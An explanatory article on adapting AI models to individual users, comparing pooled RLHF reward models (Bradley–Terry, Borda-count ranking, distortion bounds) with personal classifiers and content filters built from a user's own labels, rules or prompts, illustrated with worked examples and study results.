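# Adapting AI Models to Individual Users: Personal Labelled Examples versus Shared Reward Models

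## Labels, comparisons and users who disagree

Developers fit AI models to what people want by collecting human judgments and training on them. The usual procedure for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, combines many people's judgments into one standard of a good response and applies it to every user. Another approach gives each user a separate standard. The user judges a small number of items, and a model predicts how they would judge items they haven't seen. The choice between these approaches matters most where people want different things, for instance in how long an answer should be or which comments a forum should hide.

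### Classifiers and reward models

A classifier is a model that assigns an item to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "keep" and "remove" for forum comments. It needs the item in numerical form, which for text is usually an embedding. This is a list of numbers that a trained language model computes from a passage, so that passages with similar content get similar lists. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, turned the opening prompts of several thousand chatbot conversations into embeddings of 768 numbers and grouped the similar ones, which sorted 70 per cent of the prompts into 22 topics. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, represent each prompt and its response by 4,096 numbers.

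Once the text is in this form, the classifier can be very small. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) fitted a separate logistic regression for each of 1,000 simulated users, to predict from features such as formality and length whether a response was among those the user liked most or least. A personal classifier is a model that predicts the label one particular user would give. The seed examples are the items that user has labelled for it, and the unlabelled pool is the much larger collection the user has not judged. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, the pool came from 149,632 items, while no user had supplied more than 150 judgments.

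A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, higher for better responses, rather than a category. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built a reward model by taking a language model that could already summarise, adding an output layer that produces the score, and training the whole model on people's choices between two summaries of the same text.

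The scores can then train or steer a language model. In training, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Without a constraint, this training drives the language model towards text unlike anything the reward model learned from, where its scores are unreliable. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the original model's. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the penalty is light, a small difference in score can shift a lot of probability from one response to another, which magnifies any mistake in the scores. Steering needs no retraining. The language model writes several responses, and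 the system shows the user the highest-scoring one.

### From comparisons to scores

The raw material of most reward models is the comparison, a user's judgment that one response is better than another response to the same prompt. To get from comparisons to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate, and nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of responses a and b, then

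P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Suppose a has a score of 2 and b a score of 1. The difference is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability that the person chooses a is 1/1.37, or about 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. In training, the loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the person chose a and about 1.31 if the person chose b. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the total loss over all comparisons as low as it can. A shared reward model is trained on the pooled comparisons of many people and uses the same scores for every user.

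Researchers usually test the resulting model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the user's preferred response higher. The size of the difference between the two scores does not affect this measure.

### What a label adds, and what it leaves out

A label and a comparison carry different information. For a user who screens comments, the label "remove this" places a comment on one side of that user's own threshold. The judgment "this comment is worse than that one" only ranks the two comments. The user might remove both, neither or only the worse one, so the comparison rules out only the case where the user removes the better comment and keeps the worse one. Labels rank two comments only when the labels differ, so two comments that both get "remove" remain unordered.

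Ratings on a fine scale carry more information than labels or comparisons. Kirk and colleagues had participants rate responses from 1 to 100 with a slider, partly because ratings can be converted into rankings but not the reverse, and partly because a slider records how strongly a person prefers one response. A rating can also be converted into a label once the user chooses a cut-off. They acknowledge that the task is more demanding and the answers noisier, and that scores are hard to compare across people, since one person's 70 may be another's 50.

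Comparisons avoid much of this trouble, which partly explains their popularity. A person can compare two responses without the steady threshold needed to label a hundred items one by one. For the HelpSteer2 dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to rate the two responses to a prompt one after the other, because their early analysis suggested that this gave better-calibrated scores. So even absolute ratings seem to rely on an implicit comparison.

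A system can pick the better of two draft replies from their order alone, even if neither is good. Deciding which comments to hide also requires a threshold, which comparisons alone do not supply. As Wang and colleagues note, adding the same amount to all the scores for a given prompt leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged.

### Three reasons why judgments conflict

In the worked example, 27 choices in 100 go to response b. This could be because 100 people all lean towards a but each sometimes chooses b, or because 73 people would always choose a and 27 would always choose b. A single score fits both cases equally well. According to Halpern and colleagues, the standard method treats conflicting judgments as noisy observations of one common truth. Whether this simplification is reasonable depends on why the judgments conflict.

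Some disagreement between labellers is random error. A labeller misreads a response, clicks the wrong button or understands the instructions differently from a colleague. Such errors fall in different directions, so combining several judgments of the same item largely cancels them. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines and tightened their quality checks. But some of the disagreement they removed may not have been error. The checks also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the rest, and an agreement score cannot distinguish a careless annotator from one with unusual but steady taste. A final step discarded about 10 per cent of the samples because their helpfulness ratings lay too far apart, though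 Wang and colleagues recognise that such gaps can also reflect individual preference.

A second source is inconsistency within one person, who may judge the same pair differently next month. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) treat this separately from disagreement between people and doubt that human consistency exceeds 0.9. Citing earlier research, they report that people are less consistent when they have no strong view, and that consistency may also fall when the two responses barely differ. No model, shared or personal, can predict judgments that the user would not repeat.

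The remaining disagreements are lasting differences, where one person prefers a, another prefers b, and each would choose the same way again. The survey that Kirk and colleagues ran before their conversations suggests where to look for them. Participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. Ratings for alignment with values averaged 54 and were spread over almost the whole scale. One survey cannot prove that these answers last, but carelessness is unlikely to explain the spread, because the same people answered the neighbouring questions so much alike.

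Lasting differences between users are the only reason to personalise. More labels can average out error, but a single score can't satisfy two users who consistently want opposite things, however much data there is. Dong and colleagues use this to set an upper limit on the gain, which they call the room for personalisation. It is the difference between how consistent users are in their own choices and how accurately a shared model already predicts those choices. If users repeat their choices 90 per cent of the time and the shared model is right 80 per cent of the time, personalisation can add at most 10 percentage points.

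The sources of disagreement are hard to separate because few datasets record the same person answering the same question twice. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, the researchers agreed with one another on only 73 per cent of comparisons, give or take 4 points, although they had set the criteria themselves. Their disagreements reflect mistakes, changes of mind and differences in taste, in unknown proportions.

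### Pluralistic alignment

Work on lasting differences is called pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI systems to serve people with different values and preferences without assuming one common standard. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of it. Suppose people ask a chatbot whether their city should ban cars from its centre.

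- An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window" of political science, the range of views that a public regards as acceptable. Someone has to decide what counts as reasonable, and a bad decision produces false balance.
- A steerably pluralistic model takes a chosen value, outlook or group along with the question, and gives the answer that follows from it. Here the difficulty is deciding which outlooks to allow. Broad ones also invite stereotypes.
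- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population does. If 60 per cent of residents favour the ban, so do 60 per cent of its answers. This suits simulated opinion polls, but it also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their frequency.

Personalisation belongs to the steerable form. Sorensen and colleagues name customisation as one of that form's main applications, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly classes personalisation as steerable because it steers a model to the values of a particular user. Personalisation is distinctive because the model gets the user's outlook from their own labels or comparisons rather than from a description such as "commuter" or "liberal". This lowers the risk of stereotyping but requires data from every user.

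### The datasets

Experiments on personalisation draw on a handful of datasets, and it matters a good deal whether the users in them exist.

Three of the datasets contain the judgments of real people. Reddit TL;DR, from Stiennon and colleagues, holds 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained hired labellers to agree with them, so the dataset probably understates differences in taste. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced a free public website of the same name and a collection of more than 100,000 votes from it. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a visitor puts a question to two anonymous models, votes for the better answer and only then learns which models they were. PRISM, from Kirk and colleagues, links 1,500 participants from 75 countries to their ratings in 8,011 conversations with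 21 language models. It has about 45 rated responses per person, which Dong and colleagues consider too few to model individuals well.

The users in the other three datasets are artificial. PersonalLLM, by Zollo and colleagues, pairs 10,402 prompts with eight responses each and defines a user as a random weighting of ten existing reward models. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that these users closely resemble people. HelpSteer2 has 10,681 prompts with two responses each, which real annotators rated from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Xu and colleagues create users from it by drawing random weights for these five attributes. P-SOUPS comes from *Personalized Soups*, by Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), who had the language model GPT-4 play annotators with opposed tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. There are two tastes for each dimension,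 so eight combinations are possible.

Simulated users are always consistent in their preferences, and the researchers who create them decide how much they disagree with each other. Dong and colleagues measured the share of comparisons on which at least one user disagreed with the others. Among simulated users, it was 100 per cent in P-SOUPS, by design, and 87 per cent in PersonalLLM. Among five human labellers from Reddit TL;DR, it was 49 per cent. A method that does well on simulated users may therefore have been tested with more disagreement and less inconsistency than it would face with real people.

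### Three positions

The simplest approach is to train one shared reward model on everybody's comparisons and accept that it will serve some users less well. The opposite approach is to train a separate classifier for each user on that user's seed examples. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) criticize both in *One Adapts to Any*, because a single model misses individual preferences and a separate model overfits, fitting the accidents of a few examples. In their middle position, users share most of the model and each has only a few parameters, called user weights. The model learns its shared part from seen users, whose judgments are in the training data, and then adapts to unseen users, who each provide a few judgments later.

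These positions differ on three questions. The first is whether the unlabelled pool can make up for the scarcity of personal labels. If it can, the main objection to a separate classifier for each user is much weaker. The second is how much personalisation improves accuracy over a shared model, and how much it reduces general ability and safety. The third is whose standard should apply when users cannot each have their own answer, as when a forum must either remove a comment for everyone or leave it up.

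## The case for one shared reward model

A shared reward model is useful to a new user from the first message. Someone who has never labelled anything gets answers shaped by thousands of other people's judgments, while a personal classifier has no data to learn from until its user supplies seed examples.

Pooling also averages out individual error. Suppose a developer asks m people, chosen at random, whether they prefer response a or response b. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on automated raters that predict how opinion divides, explains that the share who choose a is an unbiased estimate of the population's share p, with variance p(1 − p)/m. If 73 per cent of the population prefers a, the typical error is about 44 percentage points when the developer asks one person and 4 when the developer asks a hundred.

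Pooling labels from many raters reduces errors only when those errors fall in different directions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when many raters work under the same distressing conditions, the shift in their judgments can remain after pooling and affect the trained model. The argument is mathematical and its parameter values are illustrative, so nobody yet knows how large the effect is.

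With a large pool, developers can also check labellers against one another. The method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the true preference behind each comparison, scores annotators by how often they match these estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates and scores stabilise. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) applies a related idea to comparisons that people make while using a chatbot, which are plentiful but lack quality control. Users see one response from a strong model and one from a weaker model. If the population picks the strong model 70 per cent of the time and one user picks it 52 per cent of the time, their margins over 50 per cent give that user an attentiveness score of 0.02/0.20, or 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a filter can discard the user's labels. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's style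 could get the same score. Like the quality checks on HelpSteer2, both methods may discard lasting differences in preference along with careless labels.

Pooling people's comparisons also covers a broader range of requests. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset of comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a median of 67 per person. Sixty-seven comparisons can't cover tax questions, love poems and Python errors, but the pooled set can cover much of that range.

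The remaining arguments concern control. An auditor who tests a shared model once has tested the standard that applies to every user, whereas each personal model could fail in its own way. Developers can also add a safety requirement once, by including comparisons in which a refusal is preferred to a harmful answer. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study the harm done by pooling different users' preferences, but they accept that one policy for everyone may be preferable where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

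### How developers train it

The full procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

1. The developer collects prompts, and a language model writes two responses to each.
2. An annotator picks the better response. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, and usually drops the annotator's identity.
3. The training algorithm fits the reward model to all these choices by lowering the Bradley–Terry loss.
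4. The developer trains the language model on the resulting scores, subject to the penalty for moving away from its original behaviour.

In the third step, each comparison raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice. In the earlier worked example, the model gave response a a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, so an annotator who picks a widens the gap between the scores with a weight of 0.27, and one who picks b narrows it with a weight of 0.73. These changes cancel out when 73 of every 100 annotators pick a, so training settles on scores that reproduce the observed choice rate, regardless of who made which choice. According to *PEBS* (2026), a workshop paper on calibrating reward models, this kind of pooling fits an average rater who doesn't correspond to any individual annotator.

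In the ideal result of the fourth step, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/λ), where r is the response's score and λ is the weight of the penalty. Halpern and colleagues give this formula in their survey.

### The ranking that comes out

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. It gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that helps American school leavers apply to college and is trained on its customers' comparisons of responses. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students, so the reward model gives lower scores to responses that mention it. This spares most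 customers a small annoyance but seriously harms the students who need the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a score used in voting. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

The proof follows from the cancelling pushes. When training has finished, the pushes on the score of any response y add up to zero, which means that its average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. The observed rate is the Borda count, so

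Borda(y) = average over alternatives z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. In a real reward model, all the scores depend on the same parameters, which can produce worse rankings. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a fitted linear reward model can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers, because comparisons elsewhere in the data dominate the fit.

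The Borda count favors widely acceptable responses. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths. The first four columns of numbers below are utilities, which measure how much a user values each summary. The last column gives each length's average chance of being preferred to the other two.

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average utility | Borda count |
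|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary comes first although it has the lowest average utility, and only type C prefers it to both of the others.

The ranking also depends on which alternatives the developer happened to include, and how often. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, the winner changes when a third response goes from 2 to 4 per cent of the sampled alternatives, even with infinite data. To test this on real opinions, they estimated utilities from 1,519 survey questions by the Pew Research Center. For 306 questions, about a fifth, they could reorder the answers by changing how often each one appeared in the comparisons. The top answer changed for 136.

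### A majority of 60 per cent

With only two responses, the Borda count is just the share of people who choose each. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer a short answer S to a long answer L by 3 units of utility, and the other 40 per cent prefer L by 5 units. The average advantage of S is

0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2

so L is better on average. But the reward model only sees choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user who prefers S by 3 units picks it 95.3 per cent of the time, and a user who prefers L by 5 units picks S 0.7 per cent of the time. The pooled choice rate for S is

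0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.007 ≈ 0.574

To reproduce a rate of 57.4 per cent, the reward model must score S higher than L by log(0.574/0.426), or about 0.30. If the language model originally wrote S and L equally often, training with λ = 1 raises the share of S to 57 per cent, and training with λ = 0.1 raises it to 95 per cent.

Stronger preferences in the minority would barely change the pooled choice rate for S. If the minority preferred L by 50 units instead of 5, the average advantage of S would fall to −18.2, but the pooled rate would still be 57.2 per cent. This is because the logistic curve is almost flat at this distance, and somebody who already picks L nearly every time can't pick it much more often. If the original utilities were divided by ten, so that the differences were 0.3 and 0.5, the pooled rate for S would drop to 49.6 per cent and the reward model would correctly rank L first.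 Small differences fall on the part of the curve that is almost straight, where the choice rate does reflect strength of preference.

How strongly annotators feel affects training only through how consistently they choose, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that in a model of pooled training where annotators can overstate all their preferences by the same factor, each annotator always gains by choosing a larger factor.

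A defender can object that average utility is the wrong measure. Siththaranjan and colleagues concede that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and pooled comparisons reduce that weight. The units are also questionable, because in this framework preferring L by 5 units means little more than picking it 99.3 per cent of the time, and a person may always choose British spelling without caring much about it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, leaves open whether the target should be average utility, a subgroup's utility, an individual's or some robust compromise. The objection weakens the case for L in the example, but it doesn't supply a case for S, since the Borda count came with the loss function and nobody chose it for being fair to users.

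### How far pooling can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how large the gap can get. They define the distortion of a training method as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always delivers the best achievable average, and a distortion of 2 means it may deliver only half of that. In the example, if S and L are each worth nothing to the people who prefer the other, S has an average utility of 1.8 and L has 2.0, a ratio of 1.11.

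The bounds depend on a number β, which measures how closely choices follow utilities. With utilities between 0 and 1, a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 73 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 99.3 per cent of the time if β is 5. When each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. More consistent users make the problem harder, for the same reason that dividing the utilities by ten made it easier.

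In the proof, Gölz and colleagues construct a population of two groups. A small minority values one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The majority values the special response at 0 and every other response at a tiny positive amount. They choose the group sizes so that every response beats every other exactly half the time. When β is large, the special response has by far the highest average utility, but no amount of comparison data can identify it.

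RLHF does worse than this limit. Without a penalty for moving away from the original language model, its distortion grows at least in proportion to β and at most as β squared. With a restriction on how far the model may move, distortion can grow exponentially with β. This happens when one popular response, c, appears in most of the comparisons. The fitted scores of two rarer responses, a and b, then mostly reflect how each fares against c, and can put them in the wrong order. If the original model almost never writes c, the restriction stops training from making c common, so the model is left to choose between a and b.

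Nash learning from human feedback, another training method, reaches the best possible bound in both settings. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, without using a single score. So part of the loss comes from the single score and part from the comparisons themselves. All of these figures describe worst-case populations and don't predict the loss in an ordinary one.

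### What identified annotators add

Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can't tell from anonymous comparisons which response has the highest average utility, however many comparisons there are. The developer needs some information about who made them, and even knowing that two came from the same person helps. In the example, users choose S 57.4 per cent of the time overall. If every user chose S at that rate, one person's answers on two separate occasions would match 51 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent under the 60/40 split.

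Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much utility differences vary between users, then approximately correct the training loss for this variation. They developed the correction for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

An exact solution needs a label from every type of user on every pair, and it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. This follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. If three of five types of user prefer S by 3 units and the other two prefer L by 5, the odds of a unanimous vote for S against a unanimous vote for L are exp(3 × 3 − 2 × 5), or about 0.37. Unanimous votes therefore correctly favour L, but the five types would agree only about once in 7,000 tries. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no loss function of this direct kind can use the other votes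 and still find the best policy.

They tried the exact method on chatbot responses with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained on anonymous labels matched the true average utility in 89.6 per cent of test cases. Training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9 per cent, but the researchers got those labels by redrawing the votes for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people. The first figure is more relevant to the case for pooling, because it was achieved with ordinary pooled labels even though the users had opposed tastes.

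Other information can substitute for identity. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that a developer with enough data can use the time people take to choose to find the response with the highest average utility, because that time carries information about how strong their preferences are. Shirali and colleagues also suggest a more practical method, training a reward model for each type of user, averaging the scores and relabelling the data with the result. This gives everyone one standard, but the developer has to build the separate models first.

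### How defenders reply

One reply is to keep a single model but have it predict a spread of scores for each response, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call distributional preference learning. In the simpler version, the model gives each response a mean and a variance, and the probability that response a beats response b is the probability that a random draw from a's distribution exceeds one from b's. A developer can treat a wide spread as a warning that people disagree about the response or that labelling instructions conflict over it.

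They tested the idea on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The test used "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
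| Distributional, both, scored by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, scored by worst case | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows come from a version that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. Scoring by worst case means using a value near the bottom of the predicted spread, so a response has to look acceptable under both standards. This roughly halved the failures of the ordinary combined model but lowered accuracy by two points. The language models date from 2023, and today's would give different numbers. The result also qualifies the argument that safety requirements can be built in once, because mixing safety judgments with everything else in a single ordinary score raised the failure rate from 3.7 to 25.1 per cent.

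The spread doesn't show who disagrees, so it can't be used to give S to the people who want it. It also doesn't recover the missing information about how strong the preferences are. A pooled rate of 57.4 per cent is consistent with a small difference in means and a narrow spread, or a large difference and a wide spread. Scoring by worst case is itself a way to settle disputes, and it favours responses that nobody strongly dislikes.

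A second reply is to give the shared model more context. If a user writes "keep answers short" in their settings and the reward model receives this instruction as input, people who prefer S and people who prefer L no longer disagree about the same input. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) applies this idea to groups. Its algorithm learns one policy that can answer differently depending on which groups a user belongs to, and the groups may overlap. With enough data, every group gets the best distortion bound that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning without groups.

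The developer has to name the groups in advance and know which group each user belongs to, during both training and use. The guarantee is weaker for small groups because the error depends on how many comparisons come from the group. If the groups are unrelated to taste, the worst-case bound is no better than before. Written instructions don't need named groups, but they require people to know what they want and put it into words, which is harder than picking the better of two answers.

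The most modest reply is to keep one shared model for tasks on which people mostly agree. Halpern and colleagues note that pooling has worked well on such tasks. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, even when people disagree, pooling ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Random mistakes may well meet this condition, but disagreement about Pell Grant information doesn't, because opinions differ far more about it than about most other advice.

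Areas of agreement are hard to find because the developer only sees agreement among the people who supplied comparisons. If nine in ten of the college chatbot's annotators came from well-off families, they would almost all agree that the chatbot should leave out the grant.

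## The case for a separate classifier for each user

A personal classifier is trained only on one user's labels, so other users' preferences can't override those of someone with unusual needs or tastes. For example, a student who needs the Pell Grant can correct their classifier in a college chatbot by labelling a few responses.

The clearest use is a personal content filter, which hides comments or posts for one user and leaves them visible to everyone else. *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) discusses a comment that praises someone's latest "zinger" and bets that they win over all kinds of people, which some readers see as harassment and others as harmless sarcasm. The study measured such disagreement with Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score on the same scale as Cohen's kappa. For toxicity,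 alpha was 0.14 among crowd workers, and 0.27 and 0.40 in two pools of annotators experienced in subjective labelling. It was 0.27 among LGBTQ annotators and 0.20 among African American annotators, so a filter for each demographic group would still leave a lot of disagreement within the group.

Supporters of personal filters conclude that each user is the authority on what their own filter should hide. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) treats every label as a valid expression of one person's perspective rather than as an error measured against a common standard.

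Users can also check the standard that a personal classifier applies. They can look through the seed examples, reverse a label and retrain in seconds. Their labels never have to leave their phone if it also runs the model that computes the embeddings. The classifier is small enough for a phone to store and train, because a logistic regression on embeddings of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 parameters, which take up about 16 kilobytes.

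### Building a personal filter

1. The system computes an embedding for every comment in the unlabelled pool. It does this once, and the same embeddings serve every user.
2. The user labels a first batch of comments "keep" or "remove".
3. The system fits a small classifier to these seed examples. Logistic regression does this by lowering the same kind of loss as Bradley–Terry training, with labels in place of comparisons.
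4. The classifier gives every unlabelled comment a probability that the user would remove it.
5. The system shows the user the comments whose probabilities are nearest 0.5, adds the new labels to the seed examples and fits the classifier again. It repeats this until the user stops.
6. The finished filter hides every comment above a cut-off. The user can lower the cut-off to catch more, or raise it to spare more harmless comments.

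In uncertainty sampling, the user next labels the comments whose predicted probability of removal is closest to 0.5. Suppose three comments have removal probabilities of 0.97, 0.55 and 0.08. The user will almost certainly remove the first, so that label would give the classifier little new information. The expected information from the user's label is 0.19 bits for the first comment, 0.99 bits for the second and 0.40 bits for the third.

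The accuracy of the probabilities depends on the user's labels. If a user has never labelled a threat, the classifier may give every threat a high probability of "keep", and uncertainty sampling won't select any of them for labelling. The comments it selects are unusually hard to classify, so the classifier's accuracy on them is a poor estimate of its accuracy on a typical day's comments. To measure that, the user has to label a separate random sample.

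### Examples, rules and prompts

Users can also describe their standard in words. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people with no programming experience, most of them undergraduates, to try three ways of building a filter. The participants imagined that their YouTube videos about gun control had gone viral. Each first labelled 100 real comments as a personal test set, then spent 15 minutes on each method, in random order.

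- With labelling, participants marked comments chosen by uncertainty sampling. The system fitted a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each number in an embedding as a separate piece of evidence for or against removal.
- With rules, they listed phrases to block. A rule could require a phrase from each of two lists and allow one exception, and the system suggested similar phrases and caught spelling variants.
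- With prompts, they described the unwanted comments in ordinary language, with examples if they liked. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 then judged each comment.

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is a poor measure here because participants wanted to remove only 35 per cent of comments on average, so a filter that removed nothing would be 65 per cent accurate. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured precision, the share of removed comments that the user wanted removed, and recall, the share of unwanted comments that the filter removed. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

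Suppose a user wants 35 of 100 comments removed. Filter A removes 30 comments, 21 of them correctly, and filter B removes 44, 28 of them correctly. Both filters are 77 per cent accurate, but B has a higher F1 score. A has 70 per cent precision and 60 per cent recall, giving an F1 score of 65 per cent, while B has 64 per cent precision and 80 per cent recall, giving an F1 score of 71 per cent.

The experiment produced a similar pattern. This table gives the differences between methods after 15 minutes, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

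| Comparison | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus labels | −0.3 | +7.4 | +20.5* | +14.1* |
| Prompts minus rules | +0.1 | −2.3 | +23.2* | +10.5* |
| Rules minus labels | −0.4 | +9.7* | −2.7 | +3.6 |

Prompting did best, mainly because it caught many more of the unwanted comments. It was no more accurate than the other methods, so its advantage matters most to users who would rather lose some harmless comments than see abuse.

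Prompting was also the fastest method, reaching 95 per cent of its best F1 score within five minutes on average. Between five and fifteen minutes, its lead shrank from 15.5 points to 10.5 over rules and from 15.9 to 14.1 over labels. Rules and labels were still improving when the time ran out, so a longer session might have narrowed the gap further, though labels were catching up slowly.

Which method people found easiest depended on what they wanted. Labelling suited those who could recognise an unwanted comment but couldn't explain what made it unwanted, and participants rated it less demanding and less frustrating than the other two methods. People with clear, general preferences, such as hiding calls for violence, found prompts easiest. Rules worked well for a particular topic or event. One participant said they would use them to avoid news of a bombing that had affected them personally.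 When Wang and colleagues asked participants to rank the methods overall, none ranked significantly higher than the others.

Participants had trouble refining their filters with all three methods. They tended to add new categories of unwanted comments and seldom made the existing ones more exact, so recall rose while precision levelled off or fell. The language model sometimes kept a comment that the user had pasted into the prompt as an example of what to remove. In response, some participants wrote rule-like prompts that listed insults, and others filled their prompts with examples.

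Labelling had its own difficulty, because participants couldn't tell which labels had caused a mistake. One participant worried that if the unwanted comments happened to mention Texas, the classifier would remove everything about Texas. This weakens the claim that a personal classifier is easy to check, because users can see every example they gave but not what the classifier inferred from them.

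Labelling also exposes people to the content they want to avoid. Participants read an average of 133 comments when labelling and 53 when writing prompts, and Wang and colleagues chose the comments so that about half were toxic. Gajewska and colleagues warn that personal filters can shift the work of protection from the platform to the people under attack. They propose that platforms keep removing severe abuse for everyone, and that users who don't want to build a filter be able to subscribe to one maintained by an organisation they trust.

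On half of the test comments, no more than 75 per cent of the participants agreed on a label. Even a shared filter that always followed the majority would therefore match at most 87.5 per cent of individual labels. Some of the shortfall would come from careless labelling, but much of it probably reflects the differences between users that personal filters are meant to accommodate. The experiment didn't include a shared filter, so it can't show whether any of the personal filters would have beaten one.

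### Personal filters with newer models

Language models have no access to what a user leaves unsaid, even though they have improved a great deal since 2023 and should now misread fewer prompts. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Deliberation*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 models to build image filters with nine people who had no professional experience of content moderation. The filters had to recognise either "healthy food" or "paid to play", a kind of clickbait that promises unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Each person built one filter with the paper's new system and the other with an image search engine and a prompt they refined by hand. The table gives average F1 scores.

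| Concept and method | Short description only | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, new system | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, new system | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.79 |

In three of the four groups, a short description conveyed the user's meaning poorly to the model. The new system improved on the description by breaking the concept into parts and searching for borderline images, such as a salad in creamy dressing. The user labelled these images and could explain the labels. A language model then wrote several revised definitions, and the system kept the one with the highest F1 score on all the user's labels so far. The two healthy-food groups were very small and differed greatly at the start, so the results can't establish how much better the new system is than refining by hand.

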